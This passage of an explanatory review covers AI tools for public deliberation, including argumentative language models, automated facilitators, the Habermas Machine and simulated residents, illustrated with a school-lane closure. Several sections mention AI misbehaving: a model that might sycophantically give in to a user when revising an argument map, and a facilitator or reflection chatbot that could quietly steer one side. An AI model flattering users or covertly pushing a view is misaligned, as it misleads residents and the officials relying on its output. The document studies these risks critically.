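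The officer can also switch formulas during the debate. The quadratic energy model subtracts the total strength of the attackers from that of the supporters to get z, then moves the base score z²/(1 + z²) of the way towards 1 or 0. Under this model, the claim starts at 0.52 instead of 0.6. After the objection, the parent's prediction falls only to 0.64, and the claim ends just above 0.5. If 0.5 is the threshold between yes and no, the objection reverses the verdict under the other formula but not under this one. A council should choose the formula before the debate, or publish both results.

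### What an objection is guaranteed to do

OmouAI builds on argumentative language models (ArgLLMs). *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced these to judge whether statements are true. An ArgLLM prompts a language model to give arguments for and against a statement and to score them, then calculates the statement's strength. A person can then change a score or add an argument. In one example, an ArgLLM wrongly rejected a statement because of an attacking argument scored at 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5, on the grounds that the argument was fallacious, corrected the verdict.

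Freedman and colleagues define two properties that make such challenges predictable. Both depend on whether an argument is ultimately for or against the claim. An argument is a "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and a "con" if the number is odd. The officer's point about lunchtime attacks an argument for closure, so it is a con. A reply attacking that point would be a pro.

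- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never weakens the claim, and raising that of a con never strengthens it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never weakens the claim, and adding a con never strengthens it.

DF-QuAD has both properties. An ordinary chatbot has nothing similar, since the same objection might change its answer one day but not the next.

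Vasileiou and colleagues say these properties guarantee that a user's intervention always moves the verdict in the intended direction, but under DF-QuAD the verdict may not move at all. If a persona has already attacked the claim with a strength of 1, the combined attack is already 1, so the officer's additional attack changes nothing. Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of the properties, so an intervention does have an effect, though it may be tiny.

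The guarantee also does not ensure that the intervention is right. If the officer misremembered the accident records, the claim would still fall by the same amount. As in Nora's system, only the user can intervene, so the real shopkeeper gains nothing unless someone lets him use the system.

Other researchers have extended what a person can challenge. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) covers changes to the weight of a link. An officer who accepts that shops will lose trade, but thinks the loss should count for little here, could weaken the link without disputing the prediction. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) lets a person correct a general graph from which the system derives its graph for each case. In its radiotherapy example, small changes to base scores stopped the system from recommending a high dose for elderly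 patients. A council could similarly correct an argument about pedestrian bridges for every school at once, but a bad correction would also affect them all.

### Reasoning with people

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, make the general case for such systems. They want software agents to reason with people instead of for them, much as Girle and colleagues proposed in 2003. Someone then had to write the arguments and rules by hand, as Nora did for the school junction. Language models can now do much of that work by extracting arguments from ordinary text and generating new ones.

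In the proposed design, a language model produces the arguments and a separate program evaluates them. Each argument links to the passage of text it came from, so that people can spot invented evidence. When someone changes the graph, the program recalculates everything that depends on the change. For example, a system might recommend a drug because it treats the patient's condition. If a doctor then adds a reason the patient should not take it, the recommendation changes.

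In this division of labour, software handles the large volume of evidence, while people set the goals and notice when a formally valid conclusion is unacceptable in practice. OmouAI has the first and third parts of the design, but its description doesn't mention links from arguments to sources. An officer who reads that "studies show" a loss of trade would have to find the studies themselves.

### How good are the generated arguments?

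Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on 500 statements from each of three sets: common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exam questions. Half the statements were true. The team compared ArgLLMs with asking the model directly and with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Averaging their results over the seven models gives these accuracies.

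| | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| ArgLLM, statement starts at the model's own estimate | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| ArgLLM, statement starts at 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |

The ArgLLMs here used one supporter and one attacker, and adding a second layer of arguments made little difference. Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain of thought, which is fair for the third row. But OmouAI starts its claims at 0.5, as in the last row, where accuracy was lower on all three sets. A neutral start is defensible for policy, because a council has no reason to count the model's prior opinion on Mill Lane. However, it removes the most accurate part of the system, so the result depends entirely on the generated arguments, which did only slightly better than chance on the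 medical questions.

The models in that test are now old, but the gap persists with a newer one. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict the outcomes of real debates, such as which side gained more of the audience or won a Supreme Court case. The model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly, but as an ArgLLM starting at 0.5 it was right only 65.7% of the time with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two.

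Han and colleagues' own method did better, reaching 78.4%. It writes arguments from the perspective of each person who spoke in the debate. It also scores an argument's soundness separately from its relevance, and starts from another model's estimate instead of 0.5. Without the last two features it still scored 72.4%, so much of the improvement over the ArgLLM seems to come from using the real speakers' perspectives. This is a reason for a council to enter what residents have said before asking a model to imagine what they might say.

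The calculation helped most when the starting estimate was uncertain. When confidence in that estimate was at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Predicting who wins a debate also differs from finding the best policy, which has no known correct answer to check against.

### Repeating an argument makes it stronger

With numerical strengths, unlike in Dung's scheme, repeating an argument increases its effect. Suppose the claim for closure has one supporting and one attacking argument, both at 0.6, so the claim stays at 0.5. If a second persona makes the supporting argument again in different words, the combined support under DF-QuAD is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.6) = 0.62.

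| Copies of the supporter | Claim under DF-QuAD | Claim under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

With the attacker at 0.6, the claim's strength never exceeds 0.7 under DF-QuAD, however many copies of a supporting argument are added. Under quadratic energy it can approach 1, so repetition is more effective under that formula, even though it has the stricter guarantee for objections.

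Language models are prone to such repetition. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by people and by five leading models on the same public questions. In debates from the *New York Times*, 65% of the people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3% of the models'. Giving a model a particular writer's main argument, background and tone only partly reduced the repetition. When a model wrote on behalf of different people who shared a main argument, about 18% of its supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41% for people. Several personas running on one model may therefore look like independent supporters while making the same point.

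OmouAI shows the model the arguments already attached to a target, which should prevent some duplicates. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to a similar system that rejects a new argument if its text is too similar to that of an existing one. The similarity threshold has to be set carefully, because "closure will push cars onto Station Road" closely resembles the same sentence about another street, though the two are different arguments.

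ARGORA can delete one argument and recalculate, to show how much the verdict depended on it. Duplicates also make this explanation misleading. With five copies of the supporter, deleting one lowers the claim's strength by less than 0.01 under DF-QuAD, so each copy looks unimportant, even though deleting all five lowers the strength from 0.69 to 0.2.

### Exact calculations on doubtful scores

If a claim starts with a neutral score and has one supporter and one attacker, it ends above 0.5 whenever the supporter has the higher score. The formula then only compares two numbers, and in OmouAI both may come from the language model. If the model had scored the parent's prediction at 0.55 instead of 0.8, the officer would have seen a case against closure before objecting to anything.

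There is little evidence that models can score arguments this precisely. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) found that asking the model directly for a score worked better in ArgLLMs than much more complex methods. But *ArgBench* (2026) reports weak results when three open models rated arguments as low, average or high in quality. On one collection, the models scored between 0.26 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference ratings. Rating arguments is hard partly because their quality often depends on the audience.

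The errors may also be systematic. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, all of which tended to favour common arguments over unusual ones. When one evaluator compared human and model arguments that made the same point, it favoured the model's version in 87% of debates. If OmouAI's model scores in the same way, a generic prediction about lost trade could score higher than the real shopkeeper's point that his only delivery comes at 8.30.

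OmouAI avoids part of this bias by letting users score their own arguments. But a confident user then gives a poor argument a higher score than a hesitant user gives a good one. Users' scores also aren't comparable with the model's, because they reflect a person's confidence rather than a model's assessment.

Personas with fixed values, especially a devil's advocate, should expose the user to more disagreement than a chatbot would, but Vasileiou and colleagues do not report testing this. The officer could still get a favorable result by choosing sympathetic personas or by repeatedly asking the parent persona for more reasons to close the lane, each of which could raise the score. To guard against this, someone who opposes the claim could choose half the personas, and both sides could get the same number of requests.

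A model can also give in to a user when it revises a graph. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a chat system of the same name with editable argument maps. In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept another request to review a paper, and the map rates accepting at 40%. The researcher raises the score of one argument, about having the capacity, from 0.6 to 0.9, and the rating rises to 52%. The model then reads the edit and a note from the researcher and removes an opposing argument, which raises the rating to 63%. The note had answered that argument, so the removal may be justified, but a sycophantic model would have done the same. Showing the 52% and the 63% separately lets people see which part of the change came from their own correction.

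### Trials with people

The OmouAI paper reports no trial with users. Vasileiou and colleagues, who make a general case for such systems, ask whether correcting a machine's arguments saves time compared with working alone, whether joint decisions contain fewer errors, how easily people can find and fix mistakes, and how much mental effort it takes. Trials of related systems have only partly answered these questions.

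Seeing a model's arguments does not necessarily improve people's judgement. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people's estimated chance of answering correctly rose from 56% to 69% after they interacted with a language model. Those who also saw the model's arguments gained no more accuracy than those who did not, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. Their average Brier score, which is higher when people are confident but wrong, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others.

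People may also prefer formats that help them less. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 participants the same solutions in six formats, some with planted errors. Participants preferred solutions organized into plans or subproblems but were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the preferred formats, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often. The study did not test argument maps, which might do better or worse. Nowak and colleagues plan to test whether maps help people detect planted errors.

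*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on editing a graph, from a trial with four professionals. The system extracts arguments from documents into a shared graph, and the model's proposals enter the working argument only when a person accepts them. In one example, a city debates protected bike lanes. The graph separates the evidence (fewer cyclists are hurt on such streets) from the assumption that makes it relevant (safer infrastructure reduces crashes) and from exceptions, such as streets where removing a lane would obstruct emergency vehicles. A critic can then accept the injury figures and still dispute the assumption. The professionals found that the role of evidence in an argument differs from its standing, which depends on things like its source and age. They also found that the fixed structure sometimes conflicted with how they work.

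*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) reports the trial closest to a council meeting. The tool processed deliberations among 19 students about a greener campus, then generated absent stakeholders, such as a local business owner, who objected to what the students had said. It had no argument graph and calculated no verdict. Participants strongly agreed that it prompted discussion of missing perspectives, and some groups added questions about small businesses to those they put to a panel of experts. They found the generated questions less useful because they were often too general.

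The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had spent the day in other discussions and there was no comparison group. One participant warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming a poor substitute for inviting them, and suggested that it present missing points without attributing them to invented people. OmouAI could label the Mill Lane objection "possible loss of trade" instead of attributing it to an invented shopkeeper, so the officer would still have a reason to consult the real one.

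## Software that moderates discussions among citizens

OmouAI places one user among simulated participants. In other systems, real people do the arguing, and software sorts their contributions, prompts them for more or drafts a conclusion. This lets many more people take part than a human moderator could follow. But a moderator has power even without arguing for anything, because a group is more likely to discuss a point that appears on the board than one that doesn't.

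### Sorting posts into issues and ideas

Takayuki Ito's research group in Japan developed D-Agree, an online forum with an automated facilitator, and has used it for city-planning discussions in Nagoya and Kabul. D-Agree organises posts according to a scheme from 1970 called the issue-based information system (IBIS). An issue is a question, an idea is a possible answer, and pros and cons are reasons for and against an idea. Part of a discussion about Mill Lane might look like this:

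- Issue: How can we make the school gate safer?
  - Idea: Close the lane at school times.
    - Pro: Children could cross without watching for cars.
    - Con: Drivers would use Station Road instead.
  - Idea: Employ a crossing guard.
    - Pro: The lane would stay open for customers.

The facilitator updates this tree as people post and adds messages to move the discussion along. In this example, it could ask for drawbacks of the crossing guard, since nobody has named any.

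*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Ito group's facilitator led to more comprehensive discussions and more satisfied users. It also cites a 2024 study in which people who brainstormed with several IBIS-based agents produced more ideas per person and hesitated less than people in groups without agents. Neither finding shows whether a city's plans improved.

Sorting can also change how a post is counted. Suppose a parent writes, "Why should children have to wait for cars?" A program might file this as a new issue and ask everyone for ideas about it. The parent probably meant it as a reason to close the lane, so that idea would be missing a pro.

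Bhatia and colleagues' own design lets people see how the software has read their text before anyone else does. It uses three agents built on language models:

- The Socratic Guide asks questions about a draft and may suggest sources. Writers can revise their text in response or ignore the questions, but they can't reply.
- The Reflector turns the draft into a personal graph of claims and evidence, which changes with each revision.
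- The Curator adds the finished text to a shared graph, where it groups related arguments and merges near-duplicates. It keeps links to the original posts.

The Curator works on a text after the writer has submitted it. Suppose it merges "parents' cars block the lane" with "parked cars force wheelchair users into the road" and labels the result "parking is a problem". The point about wheelchair users is then visible only to readers who follow the link. Bhatia and colleagues describe filters that help people find their own contributions in the shared graph, but no way to undo a merge. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that interfaces keep links to evidence and let users correct both the premises and the relations between arguments. A council could allow such corrections by letting either writer split a merged claim.

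Guided Sensemaking is still a proposal. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate it with a classroom discussion and leave tests of learning, bias and larger groups to future work.

### Deciding when to step in

People in a live chat have less time to study a map of the arguments. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested a facilitator that joins the conversation instead. They gave 138 groups of three people a hiring decision with three candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members saw four of the attributes, and each also saw two that the others didn't. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what its members knew, as the parent, shopkeeper and engineer did to arrive at a morning closure.

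The program checks for new messages every ten seconds. When it finds one, a language model (GPT-5) scores from 0 to 100 how much each of three interventions would help: a summary, a nudge to someone who has said little, and a devil's advocate message against a hasty agreement. If the highest score is above 70, GPT-5 writes that message. If someone posts in the meantime, the program discards the message and starts again.

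Some groups had a shared facilitator that wrote to everyone. In others, each member had a private one.

| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Privately held facts shared about that candidate, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Facilitation raised the success rate from 32.6% to 56.5%. However, a group succeeded only if its vote was unanimous, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a facilitator. Part of the gain may therefore come from persuading the last member to agree rather than from better judgement. Only the shared facilitator clearly increased the number of private facts that members revealed about the best candidate, and groups with that facilitator still left more than half of those facts unmentioned.

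The facilitator could not see the candidates' ratings, so it could not identify the right choice. A council can't keep a model equally uninformed about whether to close Mill Lane, because the model's training data probably includes many arguments about closing streets near schools. The model could then send devil's advocate messages more often when a group is about to reject closure than when it is about to accept it. Group members could at least notice a one-sided intervention from a shared facilitator, but with private facilitators nobody sees the messages that others receive.

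Asking participants how they felt may not reveal such problems. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), where groups divided money among charities, people rated feeling heard at 4.5 on average without a facilitator and 4.4 with one that summarised the discussion. Satisfaction was 4.5 in both cases. A council could better check its facilitator by logging every intervention, including the scores that triggered it, and publishing the log after the meeting.

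### Drafting a statement for the group

The Habermas Machine goes further and writes the group's conclusion. Researchers at Google DeepMind named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described it in 2024. A typical group has five members, who never talk to each other.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
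3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program treats these predictions as votes and makes a shortlist.
5. The members rank the shortlisted statements themselves, and the program counts their votes to find a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine then drafts and ranks revised statements, and the members vote again.
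7. The members say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

The program counts votes by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins, and a further rule covers cases where none does. Near-identical statements don't split the vote. This avoids the problem in OmouAI's graphs, where repeating an argument made it stronger.

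Every member's vote has equal weight, but this alone doesn't protect a minority. If three of five residents rank the same statement first, it wins under the Schulze method, even if the other two strongly dislike it. Any influence the two have must come from how the model writes its drafts and uses their critiques.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine with 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, 75 groups compared its statements with those of a human mediator. The mediator was a participant whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning statements. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly when the analysis controlled for length.

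This lead over amateur mediators is modest and applies only to first drafts, because the human mediators did not receive critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question. A group split three to two scores 20, and a group split four to one scores 60. Groups scored about eight points higher on average after using the machine, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of discussions that ended with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

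People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer together, so the group statement seems to help people converge. It may not matter whether a person or software writes it, since Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

They also estimated how much the minority's opinions influenced the text. Minorities made up 29% of members on average and had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after critiques. If a council skipped the critiques to save time, its minorities would lose that extra influence. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this result holds only on average, so a particular minority may have no influence. It looks for voting rules that would guarantee every minority some influence and let each one avoid the statements it disagrees with most.

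The team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Agreement rose by a similar amount. Support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. These sessions had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts. If all five Mill Lane residents wrongly believed that the shops get no deliveries before nine, the machine could include that belief in their statement.

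### Can the members challenge the machine?

Vasileiou and colleagues object that the Habermas Machine is a "black box" mediator that doesn't show the reasoning behind its statements. Members have some control, since they can turn their opinions into critiques, vote on the shortlist and reject the revision. But they can't see the predicted rankings that determined which drafts reached them.

Revel and Pénigaud note in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) that the machine infers these preferences instead of collecting them from members, and that members rank only the top four statements. With 32 drafts, members would never read the other 28. Suppose the model predicts that three of five residents prefer a draft about a short closure to one about a crossing guard, but is wrong about one of the three. The residents' vote can correct the mistake only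 if both drafts are on the shortlist.

The hidden simulated election contributed more than any other part of the machine to statements that people endorsed, according to a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* The essay warns that the predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. It suggests showing members the predictions during the discussion and letting them correct any that are wrong. The system could also ask members what they want when a prediction is uncertain. These changes would answer much of the black-box objection, although members would still not know why the model had written one draft and not another.

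The machine ran on Chinchilla, an older and relatively small model that its researchers had trained on people's ratings of earlier statements. It still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only instructions to follow, so a council could not assume that an ordinary chatbot would do the job as well.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández makes the more basic objection that members write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, so they never have to defend a reason to someone who disagrees. A deliberation dialogue, as defined here, is an exchange, and the machine's members exchange nothing directly. Palomo Hernández also objects that a language model and the designers chose the questions, but accepts that a group could use the tool with its own questions.

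Palomo Hernández also argues that the design treats a discussion that ends without agreement as a failure. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of views, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of a settled disagreement. Revel and Pénigaud note that new instructions could make the machine highlight disagreement. For Mill Lane, a vague call for balance would be less useful to councillors than a statement that everyone wants a safer gate but residents disagree about how much trade to risk.

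Habermas rejected the association. The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) relays a German newspaper report in which he said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar criticism from a scholar named Volpe. In Volpe's reading, Habermas requires people to enter a discussion open to agreement, but doesn't make agreement the purpose of the discussion. Expected approval may therefore be the wrong criterion for a machine to use when selecting statements.

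Some of that approval may also depend on how participants saw the machine, since they knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that people may have trusted the algorithm because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. Residents who think the result is objective have less reason to look for what it left out.

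### What disappears from a summary

Checking for omissions becomes harder as a consultation grows, because nobody can read every contribution. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares summaries that 18 language models wrote from 3,000 opinions on ten public questions. The models tended to leave out minority positions. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities extra weight, but that system had special training and a round of critiques, which an ordinary summariser lacks.

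Asking a second model to check the summary doesn't solve the problem. Language models' ratings of the summaries correlated at less than 0.4 with people's ratings, and even a model the researchers trained for the purpose reached only about 0.48. The council should therefore send a draft summary to the people who contributed and ask each one whether it covers their point.

The essay on the Habermas Machine proposes splitting a large group so that the process stays open to inspection. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where their own points had been left out.

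But repeated summaries can also make a minority view look like the majority's. Suppose 1,000 residents sit at tables of ten, with ten tables in each of ten clusters, and each statement follows the larger side. A view could then win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is only 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 residents. The machine is designed to find compromises, so its results should be less extreme, but a council should still put the final statement to a vote of all 1,000.

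### Questions before people meet

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that software should make information easier to access without cutting short the work of understanding other people and reconsidering one's own view. One way is to use the software before the discussion and then remove it.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this in an experiment with 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Each person read a short briefing on one of three US policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid health coverage, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot about their view, others answered similar questions in writing, and the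 rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy for ten minutes in a text chat with no software taking part.

The chatbot's instructions were to help people explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and understand how an opponent might reason. Its neutrality rules told it not to:

- argue for or against the policy
- praise or criticise the person's position
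- try to make the person less extreme, or suggest that changing one's mind is better
- invent counterarguments just to challenge the person
- apply emotional pressure

It could raise one opposing consideration, but not a series of them. It had no access to the web, so if someone asked for a fact, it suggested a search they could do themselves.

The main outcome was the Discourse Quality Index, which scores messages for features such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and seeking agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and those that had written alone (d = 0.27), where d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. About 62% of chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members initially disagreed, where d was 0.38 compared with the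 video. Writing alone did not significantly improve the discussion.

People who had used the chatbot also reported slightly more empathy for opponents (d = 0.15) and a better understanding of their reasons (d = 0.17) than people who had written alone. After the discussion, most differences in attitudes between the three conditions had faded, but the difference in empathy remained.

The experiment measured how people talked but did not test whether they reached better decisions. The chatbot also gave people practice in the behaviour that raises scores on the index. The same model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores might have been biased towards a style the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scores against those of another Google model and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found them consistent.

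The chatbot did change some people's minds, but mainly by making the change happen earlier.

| | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the policy before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change from start to finish, on a seven-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between the group's most distant members during the discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

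Opinions also moved in the same direction in all three conditions, which suggests that the chatbot did not systematically push people to one side. Li and colleagues warn that it could still do so on another topic. They recommend auditing such tools and publishing the instructions, and they print their own chatbot's instructions in full.

Reading the instructions isn't enough to check that the chatbot is neutral, because it still chooses which assumption to question and which opposing point to raise. In the last two minutes it also summarises the person's view, and may supply words they later use in the group. Suppose it asked every supporter of closing Mill Lane about traffic on Station Road, but never asked opponents about accidents at the gate. Each conversation could follow the neutrality rules, and no resident would see the pattern. To reveal it, the council would have to count how often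 the chatbot raised each point with each side and publish the totals before the meeting.

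## Software that speaks for residents in public consultations

Li and colleagues' chatbot was used only before the discussion, so people made every argument themselves. Other researchers are building software that takes part in people's place. Some of it speaks for a particular person, and the rest simulates residents, using language models instructed to speak or vote as members of the public would. Campaign firms also use software, uninvited, to send officials thousands of comments in residents' names.

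Councils have good reason to be interested in software stand-ins for residents, because the people who speak at public hearings are a poor sample of the community. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026) cites a study of 115 Californian cities in which speakers were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than the average resident. A language model can take seconds to produce an opinion for a tenant who works nights, and can produce another each time the council changes its plan. This helps only if the opinion is close to what such tenants think.

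### An agent that interviews you and argues for you

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built agents that each represent one person. Each agent first interviews its person about the topic. The agents then discuss the topic under aliases, each sending one message per round, while a separate "Policy Writer" agent keeps revising a draft of the group's policy.

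The topics concerned AI governance. In an early test with invented people, the agents agreed on a written policy at the first opportunity, because general statements satisfied everyone. The researchers then changed the task to dividing a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for the others.

They tried this with 746 people in the US, each of whom went through three processes:

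- **Direct discussion:** the person debates with four agents that play other people.
- **Representation:** an agent interviews the person, then debates with the other agents on their behalf.
- **Single model:** one model interviews the person, reads four mock interviews and writes the policy alone.

When participants compared the three, they rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, representation 6.9 and the single model 6.1. Anthis and colleagues say that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure comes from one questionnaire. It is a little over half when calculated from these side-by-side ratings, and 40% when calculated from ratings given during the discussions.

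These figures measure how people felt about the process. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but the study did not check whether they would have argued the same way, and none of them deliberated with another human. Participants also changed their own budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and 13.9 after being represented. An agent that works from an interview keeps arguing for the view its person held beforehand, so an agent representing the parent on Mill Lane might never have offered the shorter closure.

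The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions among agents for invented people, to see what gives an agent influence. They measured how similar the group's final budget was to the one its person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½(|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|),

where p is the person's percentage for each priority and g is the group's. If a resident wants to split the money 70, 10, 10, 10 and the group settles on 40, 20, 20, 20, the similarity is 70.

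Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the desired budget in numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to rely on logical argument instead of personal stories made no significant difference.

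This fits poorly with deliberation, where the quality of reasons should matter more than their length. It also encourages residents to send stubborn, talkative agents, and participants with less cooperative agents did like being represented more than other participants did. A council could reduce the problem by giving everyone the same model, the same word limit and a rotating place in the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest a similar approach, giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use at any point, but have not tested it.

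### A simulated referendum on bus fares

Residents can be simulated without interviews. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) simulates votes on public transport in Chicago and Houston using language-model agents, each representing a whole community. Each of the 27 proposals on the ballot combines one of three bus fares, one of three sales tax levels and one of three fees for drivers. The agents receive a travel model's estimates of each proposal's effects, then rank or approve their preferred proposals.

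The agents' choices broadly matched the options the travel model rated best, except that the agents disliked taxes more. Some of this agreement came from giving the agents the travel model's estimates. The comparison can't show whether the dislike of taxes is realistic. GPT-4o's agents chose lower taxes and higher driver fees in Houston than in Chicago. Yan and colleagues suggest this may reflect local knowledge, but it could equally reflect a stereotype about Texas.

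Only real votes could settle such questions. In 2016, for example, voters in Los Angeles County approved a permanent sales tax to expand public transport. But a model's training data may already include that result, so a fair test would need a vote held after the training ended.

### Right on average, wrong about the groups

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did compare simulated residents with real people. In an earlier survey, 843 Americans had rated their support for affordable housing two miles from home and an eighth of a mile from home, on a scale from 1 to 4. Support was 0.465 points lower for the closer housing, and this drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than renters.

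Cai and colleagues asked eight models the same questions, about 720 times each, and specified the respondent's political party and whether the respondent owned or rented. Only Qwen 2.5 14B came close to matching the difference between human owners and renters. Llama 3.1 8B got the direction of this difference wrong, and Mistral 7B gave the housing more support when it was nearby. The table shows how much more support fell among owners than among renters.

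| | People | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Republicans | 0.335 | 0.044 |
| Independents | 0.326 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.285 | 0.242 |

The average looks good because the model's errors about Republicans and Independents partly cancel out. A planner who relied on it would wrongly conclude that Republican owners and renters react almost alike.

The model's answers also varied too little within each group. Their variance was typically about a tenth of the variance among people, so they usually fell about a third as far from the group's average as people's answers did. Three other models gave the same answer every time in at least half of the cases. If the council simulated fifty shopkeepers on Mill Lane, it might get nearly the same answer from all of them. It would then miss the shopkeeper who favours closure because his customers come on foot, although his argument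 might change the others' minds.

Running more simulations doesn't fix this. Qwen's average had a narrower margin of error than people's, so the simulation looked more precise than the survey.

The wording of the exercise also affected the results. Changing which distance came first moved Qwen's estimate of the difference between owners and renters by 0.367, more than the estimate itself. When three models had to give a reason before answering, 21% to 35% of their answers changed. A system that asks simulated residents for arguments may therefore find different opinions from one that asks them only to vote.

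Simulation can also leave some groups unrepresented. In one experiment, Mistral often failed to give usable answers, and the only complete sets of answers came from simulated Democrats, so discarding the incomplete sets would have left only Democrats.

All eight models are small and now dated, so larger, newer ones may be more accurate. However, the larger models in the test were not consistently better, and Cai and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same narrowing of opinion in other models.

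Simulated residents can still be useful for testing a consultation's design. *AGORA* (2026) has them propose, criticise, vote on and revise transit plans to study how biased participation affects the result. Its stated aim is "controlled sensitivity analysis, not behavioral realism". If the winning plan changes whenever tenants drop out of the simulation, the council should work harder to recruit real tenants.

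### Showing the disagreement and leaving the choice to people

KITA AI, which researchers at the United Nations University and their partners designed for policymakers, uses simulated stakeholders to report disagreements as well as agreements. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe three steps:

1. A language model lists who is affected by a policy and gives each simulated stakeholder a background and a set of values. The user can also supply these.
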